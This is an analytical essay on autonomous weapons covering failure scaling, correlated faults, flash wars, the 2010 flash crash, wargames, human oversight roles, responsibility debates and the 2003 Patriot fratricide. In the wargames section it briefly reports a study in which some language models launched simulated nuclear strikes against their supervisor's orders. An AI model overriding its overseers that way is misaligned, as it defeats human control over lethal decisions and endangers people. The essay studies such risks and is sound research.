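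The formula assumes that every attack by a failing weapon is wrong. A subtler fault might make only one attack in ten wrong, which would cap the total at 100, but operators would probably take longer to notice it. A weapon's range limits how many wrong targets it can find. The harm per attack depends on the warhead, the target and the target's surroundings. Scharre notes that, other things being equal, a weapon that attacks people is more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

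### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre applies this reasoning to four anti-radar weapons: the HARM missile and the Harpy, which exist, and two hypothetical drones. He supposes that all four use the same targeting algorithm and the same seeker, the part that detects a target and homes in on it.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Search for targets | Wrong attacks per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
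| HARM | Which radar to attack | Narrow view, about 4.5 minutes | At most one |
| Harpy | Which area to search | Wide area, over 2.5 hours | At most one |
| Drone with human approval | Whether to attack each radar it finds | Wide area, for hours | One for each mistaken approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | Which area to search | Wide area, perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Suppose a HARM's seeker mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. The missile will hit a friendly radar only if one is within its narrow view during the few minutes of flight. Once the pilot learns of the mistake, he can stop firing HARMs. He also chose the target radar, so he could consider beforehand whether it was in a city.

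Like the HARM, a Harpy can destroy only one radar, but it searches for longer and over a wider area, so it is more likely to come across a friendly one. Its operators can stop launching Harpies, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. If they have launched 20, the fault could cause 20 wrong attacks. Scharre describes the Harpy's damage potential as greater than the HARM's even if the warheads are the same size. The worst that a single missile can do is then the same, but the Harpy is more likely to do it, and more Harpies than HARMs may be in the air when someone discovers the fault.

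The HARM also has less time and space in which to go wrong, so comparing these two missiles does not isolate the value of a person who can intervene. Comparing the two drones isolates it better, because both could search the same area with the same missiles. One needs only a little bandwidth to send the target's location, and perhaps an image, to a remote controller, then waits for approval. The other attacks without approval, so a faulty seeker could lead it to fire all its missiles at the wrong radars, possibly across thousands of miles.

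How much the controller helps depends on how often they recognise a wrong target. Suppose each drone has ten missiles, and the controller approves each wrong target with probability a and grounds the drone the first time they spot a mistake. If the decisions are independent, the expected number of wrong attacks is a + a² + … + a¹⁰. On average, a controller who misses half the wrong targets allows about one wrong attack, one who misses 90 per cent allows about six, and one who misses 99 per cent allows about 9.5, which is hardly better than the autonomous drone's ten. Scharre's comparison depends on the controller having enough information to decide and not approving attacks merely as a formality.

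### Why copies fail together

The number of weapons, N, could become large. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the American Replicator programme aimed to build and deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. Weapons of the same type usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Scharre argues that militaries must therefore consider how much damage all the weapons of that type in operation at one time could do together.

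Shared flaws are dangerous even if they leave the average number of failures unchanged. Suppose that 1,000 weapons go into battle and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether the faults are independent or have a single cause. But the possible outcomes are very different:

| | Independent faults | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
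| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A commander whose weapons failed independently would see at least one failure in most battles and could plan for it. But if the weapons all shared a fault, hundreds of battles would usually pass without a failure before the entire force failed at once, so a long clean record would be poor evidence that the force was safe.

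Real fleets fall between these two cases, because a shared flaw does damage only where something triggers it. The eight F-22s lost their computers together because they had the same software and also crossed the date line together. Statisticians describe how closely failures go together with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all the weapons fail or none does. If each of N weapons fails with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation of the number of failures, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

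√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]).

For the 1,000 weapons above, this is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is 1. It is already 3.3 when ρ is 0.01, so even a weak link between failures makes bad days considerably worse.

Many soldiers can make the same mistake at once because they get their orders from the same headquarters, learn the same drills and rely on the same intelligence. If headquarters wrongly tells 100 crews that the enemy has captured a certain type of vehicle, many of them may fire on friendly forces who still use it. Scharre writes that humans "tend to be idiosyncratic", and that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way. This is plausible for slips of attention or misread screens, but too optimistic as a general rule. Scharre's own report describes a habit shared by many operators. After a Patriot battery shot down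 a British aircraft in 2003, a US Army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

Shared bad orders can lead many human crews into the same mistake, but the crews are still less likely to fail together than copies of a program. Some crews will notice something that does not fit and can warn the others, while exact copies of a program normally produce the same output from the same input. The weapons in a semi-autonomous fleet also share software flaws, so human controllers add protection only if they check targets with some independence from the machine and from each other. If they all trust the machine for the same reason, they are likely to miss the same errors.

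An experiment with language models, AI systems that generate text, gives limited evidence that software can be more uniform than people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had national security experts play a wargame, then asked OpenAI models to simulate teams of such experts. The experts argued, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams chose. The models did not control weapons, and OpenAI has since replaced them with much more capable ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that many simulated advisers will provide many independent opinions.

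Identical software also has an advantage, because once engineers find a flaw they can correct it in every weapon, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers, who may forget. This helps only if engineers find the flaw before it does serious damage, and an enemy may find it first. Scharre wrote in Defense One that someone who hacks a remotely piloted aircraft has to reproduce its controls to fly it. With an autonomous weapon, they would need only to change its high-level instructions, and the weapon would carry out the rest. If the same attack worked on every copy, it could turn a large part of a force against its own side.

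There is no publicly documented case of a large fleet of autonomous weapons attacking the wrong targets together. The F-22 episode shows that military machines with the same software can fail at the same moment, but those aircraft had pilots and did not attack anyone. The risk of mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own forces, is an inference from cases like this and from the way militaries copy software across machines.

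### When one wrong attack is enough

The formula counts attacks, but during a crisis the other side's response to a single attack may cause enormous harm. Scharre points out that a Harpy cannot return, so nobody can send it on patrol. Launching one is already a decision to use force. A drone that can return might patrol a disputed area before fighting begins. If it is armed and fully autonomous, its commanders may have handed it the decision to start hostilities. They might still prefer it to a piloted aircraft because it puts no crew at risk, reacts quickly, and can defend itself if the enemy jams its radio.

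*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, concludes that uncrewed systems may make states more willing to escalate deliberately, because nobody on board can die. It adds that states can escalate inadvertently because they have not settled how to treat these machines. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. People made the decisions on both sides, so the incident is evidence of unclear rules but offers little evidence about the effect of machine speed.

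The damage could be greater if both sides have autonomous weapons. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020), the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, explains why nobody can predict the result of such an encounter. Each side has to keep its algorithms secret so that the enemy cannot exploit them, which means neither can test how its weapons will behave against the other's.

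Sharkey illustrates this with two booksellers on Amazon in April 2011. Their pricing programs were simple and each was predictable on its own, but they responded to each other's prices for an out-of-print book about flies. The book usually sold for about $50, and within a week one seller was asking $23,698,655.93.

A similar feedback loop between weapons would depend on how strongly and quickly they responded. In a crude model, each attack provokes an average of k attacks in reply. If k is below 1, the exchange dies out. If k is 1.5, a single attack leads to about 130 in the twelfth round of replies. Machines that responded within ten seconds would reach that round in two minutes, before most commanders understood what had happened. If people took an hour over each reply, twelve rounds would take half a day, and leaders would have time to telephone each other. They might also choose to reply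 with less force, which would lower k.

This is the "flash war" that Scharre warned of. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, lists flash wars among the new risks that writers on military AI expect. Sharkey imagines one set in 2040, in which a sensor fault causes an autonomous Russian tank to shoot down an airliner. NATO's autonomous weapons respond within ten seconds, and 22 minutes later swarms of tanks are approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and other cities.

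No event like this is publicly known, and Sharkey's scenario requires several things to go wrong: both sides must have given machines permission to start large attacks, an accident must trigger the tanks to advance across a border, and all communication with the weapons must fail. The scenario is useful for identifying which permissions a government should be reluctant to give, but not for estimating how likely such a war is.

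### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide the main real example of automated systems reacting to each other faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. It sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A sale this large would normally take several hours, but the program finished within 20 minutes.

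For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell extremely fast, bought much of what the program sold. They then sold aggressively for three minutes, which increased the trading volume and so made the program sell faster. For the next minute and a half, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few longer-term buyers wanted them. According to official findings quoted in Mother Jones (2010), longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts on balance, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000.

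At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a report in the financial trade press, the selling program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

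The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to bring buyers back into the market. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides published by the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, also show the rebound starting with the pause. The timing does not prove the pause caused the recovery. A government advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, although FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee worried a five-second pause might be too short if major news were moving the market.

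This complicates the lesson Scharre drew when he called for "human circuit breakers". An automatic safeguard halted trading in the contract faster than any supervisor could have. People and their programs then had to use the pause sensibly. The crash is therefore good evidence for stopping a runaway process before anyone understands its cause, but weaker evidence that a person has to be the one who stops it.

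The causes are also disputed. The official report blamed the selling program and its interaction with high-frequency traders, and found no market manipulation behind the plunge, according to a New York Times summary quoted in Mother Jones. In April 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market by algorithm. An official at the US futures regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined, and that automated trading at least made the fall worse. If the charge was right, the crash happened partly because someone exploited predictable machines, as an enemy would in war.

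Sudden price falls have continued despite the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the crash. Scharre reports that rapid drops trip a handful of breakers on an average day and tripped more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. It seems that the underlying instability remained and the breakers were limiting its effects.

War differs most from the market in how a failure can be stopped. Every trade in the contract passed through one exchange, which could pause them all under rules its users had accepted. Scharre observes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". One side can halt its own weapons but may fear that the enemy will continue. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, and CME Group wanted clearer rules for doing so, but a missile strike that has killed people cannot be undone.

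In other ways, war might be less prone to such spirals than the stock market. Computers can trade thousands of times a second, but drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of missiles. Opposing weapons may also be too far apart to detect each other, whereas traders all see the same price. These physical limits would give people more time to intervene than they had in 2010, except where the weapons are already close together or the attacks are electronic.

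### What wargames have found

Researchers have used wargames because there is no real flash war to examine. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also chose how much autonomy to give their systems partly to signal resolve. A government might therefore reduce human control during a crisis to make its threats look more serious.

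Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether machines might destroy one another without anyone much caring. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and she recalled that "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

RAND calls its work exploratory, and one game cannot show how likely escalation is. The machines in a wargame do what its rules or referees dictate, so the result depends partly on what the designers already believed. RAND also ran no matching game with slower machines or more human control. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that an experimental wargame needs such a comparison, with researchers running control and treatment games in parallel to see whether the groups behave differently.

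Lamparth and colleagues' game was closer to an experiment. Its 214 participants, who had backgrounds in universities, government, intelligence or the armed forces, formed 48 teams of American advisers in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. A US aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels and had a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told each team that the weapon's accuracy was higher or lower and that its crew was well or poorly trained, choosing both at random. The teams then recommended rules for using the weapon.

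In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The researchers told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, which had varied in the first round, had no significant effect.

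The researchers scripted the accident, so we cannot use the game to estimate how often such a weapon would misfire. The results suggest, though, that the consequences of an accident depend heavily on what people think the other side wants. Human teams that had acted aggressively in the first round had a 94 per cent chance of acting aggressively after the misfire, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had tried to calm the crisis. The finding about accuracy and training is less certain. Each of the four combinations had only about a dozen of the 48 teams, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The participants were also mostly familiar with the American side and knew that nobody would really die.

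Lamparth and colleagues had language models simulate the same teams. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, though some were also more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese ships than the two newer models. These mixed results don't fit the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that military AI systems consistently recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists. In a more worrying 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, cited by Fujimoto and Benz, some of 12 later models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger. All these models chose actions in text, so the results are more relevant to AI advisers and commanders than to a drone's targeting system.

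CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran another game to find ways to prevent incidents between uncrewed aircraft and ships. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own machines even if China refused or broke its promises (Breaking Defense, 2024). This is expert judgement based on a game, so it doesn't show whether the rules would work. But it is consistent with how escalation works, because a country can slow an exchange without the enemy's agreement by making its own machines less likely to respond to every attack.

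## What does a person add as moral agent and as fail-safe?

The people who operate today's weapons do several jobs at once, and they would not all be equally missed if a machine took over. Scharre distinguishes three:

- Essential operator: the weapon cannot attack accurately and effectively without this person.
- Moral agent: the person judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether destroying a target is worth the harm to civilians nearby.
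- Fail-safe: the person can change or halt the weapon's operation if it begins to fail, or if circumstances change so that the attack is no longer appropriate.

### A missile and a church

Scharre's example of all three comes from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130 missile at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre. A weapons officer in the aircraft steers this missile by remote control, watching an infrared picture from the missile's nose. As it approached, the crew still could not see the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer said he was ditching the missile and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape of the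 flight clearly showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church, and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

The officer was an essential operator because the missile needed steering. Scharre also counts the crew as moral agents, because they decided that the target was not worth the damage to what appeared to be a church. He counts them as fail-safes too, because they aborted the attack when the scene differed from what they had expected.

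The missile worked perfectly, but the information about the target was wrong. Since the crew could see no radar, they may not have needed to make a moral judgement. Someone who cared nothing for churches would also have had a reason to divert the missile. If the radar had stood in plain view beside the church, the crew would have had the right target and still have had to decide whether to destroy it, which would make the moral judgement easier to isolate.

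Scharre took the story from a 2015 article in which Mike Pietrucha argued that the next fighter aircraft should have a crew. The story shows that a person can do all three jobs within seconds, but we cannot tell from one favourable case how often crews manage it.

### Automating the first job

A GPS-guided bomb steers itself. If the crew that dropped it could see the target just before impact and abort the attack over a data link, they could still act as moral agents and fail-safes. People and machines divide work similarly in civilian life. A machine keeps a patient on life support alive, while people decide whether to continue. Automation does most of the flying on an airliner, and the pilots are there largely in case it fails.

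The American C-RAM, a gun that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, divides the work in a similar way. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator quoted by Scharre says that the crew do not aim the gun. They check that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then press a button to authorise the shot.

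Scharre thinks the C-RAM could in theory operate safely and lawfully without a person. Its designers, working after the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, kept a human operator anyway. The software tracks friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could, but the operator can respond to situations the programmers left out.

Scharre presents the C-RAM as a model for keeping people as both moral agents and fail-safes, but the operator describes acting only as a fail-safe, because both of the operator's checks are factual. Whether to shoot down a mortar round falling on a base is rarely a hard moral question, and the commanders had largely answered it when they installed the gun.

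### How approval breaks a chain of errors

A weapon that needs approval for each attack stops and waits after each one, so a second attack does not follow automatically from the first, even if the software is faulty. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosens the coupling between attacks. It gives the operator a chance to react and adjust before the next attack, which is how Scharre's "human circuit breaker" works.

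Requiring human approval also means that the weapon fails safe when the operator does nothing. If the operator is confused, distracted or dead, a semi-autonomous weapon holds its fire, while a supervised weapon can keep attacking because it needs a person only to stop it.

Much of the benefit comes from what operators do after they notice a mistake, and the power to take a weapon out of service is worth much more than a right to veto single attacks. In the earlier example, the controller grounds a faulty drone with ten missiles on spotting its first mistake. If the controller could only refuse single targets and the drone proposed ten wrong ones, a controller who missed half of them would allow five wrong attacks on average instead of about one. A controller who missed nine in ten would allow nine instead of about six.

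The operator needs enough information to use that power. Someone who sees only a symbol marked "enemy radar" cannot tell that the symbol is wrong, and may approve the same error ten times. Scharre adds that operators need training that makes them exercise judgement, and a military culture that holds them responsible. Without these, he warns, the human may be in the loop in name only.

People can also draw on knowledge that nobody gave the machine. A soldier who receives target coordinates and realises they match his own base will assume that someone has made an error. The Patriot system had neither the sensors nor the cognitive ability to discover that it had shot down a friendly aircraft. A seeker built to find radars may have no category for a church. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov questioned his computer's warning of American missiles and judged it to be false. Scharre remarks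 that an autonomous system in his place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. A timer or a small magazine can end a failure that nobody foresaw, but a person may recognise the failure and end it sooner.

Scharre's other evidence for teams of people and machines is weaker. After the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, he founded a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams were better than either alone. But he conceded that a person with only 30 to 60 seconds per move added nothing and might introduce errors, and he expected this to become true of slower games as computers improved. The person on a chess team also helps to find better moves, which is closer to the work of an essential operator than to that of a fail-safe. And because chess has fixed rules, it never produces the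 situations in which a fail-safe is most useful, which are those the programmers left out.

### The power to refuse

An attack can be lawful and still be wrong, or at least better left undone. The laws of war generally allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants, including those who have done nothing and happen to be in the wrong place. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) bases an argument on the human ability to refuse to kill. Soldiers have often felt pity, mercy or empathy for an enemy they had orders to attack, and held back. An autonomous weapon that has selected a target will carry out its programming, so removing people from the moment of attack removes the chance to revise a decision to kill.

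Leveringhaus does not think this justifies an absolute ban. A combatant has no right to another soldier's mercy, so if autonomous weapons saved enough lives, the gain could outweigh the loss of human agency. His argument raises the standard defenders of the weapons must meet. He also admits that modern weapons had already distanced soldiers from their victims. NATO's bomber pilots over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates, released their bombs and went home.

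The AGM-130 crew fought in the same campaign and were also far from their target, but they could see what they were about to hit through the sensor in the missile's nose. A person's ability to refuse may depend less on distance than on what they can see and whether there is still time to change course.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A moral agent must also answer for an attack. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He wrote that we treat people like vermin if we kill them without meeting this condition.

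He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and nothing has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the pilot's place:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. If the weapon also learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
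- The commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into battle is in some ways like an officer who fires long-range artillery and accepts that some shells will land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander would be taking the blame for another agent's choices.
- The machine could be responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering. A machine that could truly suffer would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

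Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to abandon this rule eventually, because combat is getting faster and enemies will attack the radio links. He also doubts that approval solves the problem even now. Engineers were already developing systems that turn a pilot's sensor data into icons labelled friend or foe, and a pilot who fires at a mislabelled icon has relied on a machine's decision.

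The most developed reply, in Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), begins with the child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around northern Uganda. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Adults who give weapons to people unfit to use them are at least negligent, and so are those who deploy a machine that is almost, but not quite, a moral agent.

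Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap in blame. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", meaning how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame for the collapse. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to survive that would have wasted resources. Autonomous weapons might likewise kill some civilians without anyone deserving blame. Simpson and Müller would allow this only if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as the technology permits.

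This works better for bridges than for weapons whose failures nobody can predict. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear. Simpson and Müller use the example of a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 faultless trials. Running that many is feasible, but they would have to resemble a war that has not happened yet. If commanders deploy the weapon without such evidence, they impose a risk of unknown size on civilians. We could reasonably blame them for that even if we could not blame them for failing to predict the particular error.

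The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) argues that if the weapon is not a moral agent, responsibility falls on the people involved, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. On this view, any remaining harm is an accident, morally no different from the unforeseeable malfunction of an ordinary weapon.

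But the first premise of the safety argument is that complex weapons are bound to surprise their designers sooner or later. If so, commanders can foresee that some failure will occur, even if they can't say which, and "nobody could have known" is a poor excuse. Leveringhaus makes a similar point about those who deploy the weapons, and thinks deploying them is usually reckless outside very remote environments. He adds that states can pay for harm they did not order. The United States, for example, compensated the victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians.

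Sparrow's responsibility gap is not a strong reason to keep a fail-safe. He stipulated that the bomber in his example had not malfunctioned, and he allowed that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, it may be similar enough to artillery for the commander to remain responsible. The weapons described so far, such as the Harpy, are autonomous only in that sense. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, holding that in almost all cases some person or group will obviously be responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

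### Asaro's case for human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School and a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects in principle to letting machines decide to kill. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that individuals and states have a duty not to authorize a machine to start using lethal force unless a person has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He wanted a treaty to establish this duty before such weapons became common. In a passage that Kahn (2022) praises for its clarity, Asaro wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

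Asaro later connected this duty with unpredictability. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, reports that Asaro told a conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence that commanders feel less responsible for sophisticated systems because they cannot predict what those systems will do. He therefore wanted commanders to show that they can fully control a system before they use it. His claim about how commanders feel is plausible, but the article gives no measurements to support it. Asaro also contrasted weapons with self-driving cars, whose makers may have to pay for accidents. A military could sue the supplier of a bad weapon, but the weapon's victims have no real legal recourse.

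Critics reply that ordinary weapons already kill people whom nobody chose. Leveringhaus compares an autonomous weapon that attacks one enemy soldier instead of another with a mortar shell fired towards enemy positions. The mortar's operator doesn't know who will die, and we may never learn why the shell killed one soldier and not another. In both cases, a person decides to attack enemy combatants and chance determines which ones. So if the autonomous weapon violates the soldiers' dignity, the mortar seems to do so too.

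Sparrow later moved closer to these critics. In *Robots and Respect*, he concluded that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than opponents have sometimes claimed, but is strong enough to support a ban. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies even this, arguing that autonomous weapons show enemy soldiers no less respect than weapons that militaries already accept. Amanda Sharkey (2018) also notes that other weapons compromise dignity, and advises opponents to use several kinds of objection.

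The mortar comparison is a strong objection to the claim that dignity requires someone to choose each victim, but a weaker one to Asaro's demand for human judgement about each use of force. The mortar's operator can consider one attack on a known place shortly before the shell lands. The person who launches a Harpy approves an attack that may happen two hours later, somewhere in a wide area, in circumstances that nobody has seen, so they cannot judge whether that attack would be right.

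### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have tried to close the responsibility gap through consent. Under their 2022 proposal, summarised in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a military may use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility in advance for any action by the weapon that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes no such action will occur but agrees to take the blame if one does. The person must understand the risks and accept them freely, so a superior cannot impose the gambit or treat it as part of the job. Taddeo and Blanchard ask military organisations to support the decision with safeguards, including software that people can interpret, traceable records and regular audits.

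Officers' consent answers Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to punish them for what they could not control, but it does not make the weapon any fairer to the people it might kill, who have not consented. Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for lethal weapons because it would be a bet with other people's lives. They allow it only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill. That includes weapons meant to destroy equipment, so an anti-radar drone might qualify even though its warhead could kill the radar's crew. But they insist that the military first reduce the risk of unintended deaths as far as possible.

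If Wood is right that those who deploy a weapon are already responsible for the consequences, they don't need to accept that responsibility in a separate act. Doing so might still counter the detachment that worries Asaro, since officers who have personally accepted the blame may look harder at the risks. That depends on whether they are free to refuse. An officer whose career depends on using the weapon may accept the gambit without considering what they are agreeing to.

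### Where the roles come apart

To act as a moral agent, a person must know what the attack is for and whom it may harm, and have the authority to refuse it. To act as a fail-safe, a person must be able to see what the weapon is doing in time to intervene, and have a working means of stopping it. One person or crew may have all of this, as the crew over Kosovo did, or it may be divided among several people.

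| Weapon | Who guides it to the target | Who judges whether the attack is right | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGM-130 over Kosovo | The crew | The crew, until seconds before impact | The crew |
| GPS-guided bomb with a camera view and abort link | The bomb | The crew, until shortly before impact | The crew |
| C-RAM | The machine | Mostly commanders, in advance | The operator, before each engagement |
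| Harpy after launch | The machine | Whoever launched it, in advance | Possibly nobody |

An autonomous weapon that never malfunctioned and always attacked the kind of target its commander specified would not need a person standing by in case of a fault. But the commander could still specify the wrong targets, and a merciful person might still call off a permissible attack. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. If they are right, even perfect reliability would not make the machine a moral agent. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and maintains that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

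Even a weapon that follows its instructions perfectly can need a human fail-safe if circumstances change after launch in ways those instructions don't cover. Scharre's definition of the fail-safe role includes stopping an attack that has become inappropriate. A person may need to call off the weapon if the enemy crew surrenders or refugees shelter beside the target. The roles of moral agent and fail-safe overlap in these cases, because the person has to make a moral judgement to know that the weapon should stop.

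Conversely, an operator can have a stop button without taking part in the moral judgement. A technician might watch for signs that a weapon is firing outside its permitted area without knowing why commanders chose that area or who is in it. The technician could prevent a massacre of friendly troops while having no say in whether the war's ordinary attacks were right.

Unpredictable failure is a reason to keep a person as a fail-safe. It also gives some indirect support for keeping a person as moral agent, since a commander cannot properly judge attacks that he cannot foresee, but most of the case for a moral agent would remain even if the weapon never failed. A technician who could see a fault and cut the power in time would satisfy nearly all of the safety argument, even if he understood nothing of the war's purposes, while an officer who accepted full responsibility for the weapon but had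 no link to it would satisfy none of it.

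## What happened when people supervised automated weapons and warning systems?

Accident inquiries are the best evidence we have on whether a person at the controls limits the damage from a failing machine. We can use them to examine what the machine got wrong, what the people knew and did, and whether their actions reduced the harm. We start with the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because Scharre relies on this case and investigators examined it closely.

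A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the coalition deployed up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four other countries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew. The aircraft was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) puts the accident late on 22 March, Greenwich time, although Scharre dates it to 24 March.

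The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight path and by their failure to answer a friend-or-foe signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Its programmers had used very broad criteria, based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

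Two kinds of friend-or-foe signal could have exposed the mistake. The battery sent an encrypted query, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that the military had never properly fixed it.

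The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they knew little else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, but the weapon itself was in a semi-autonomous mode and needed the crew's approval to fire.

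The crew had about one minute to decide, and they approved the shot. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was aimed at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

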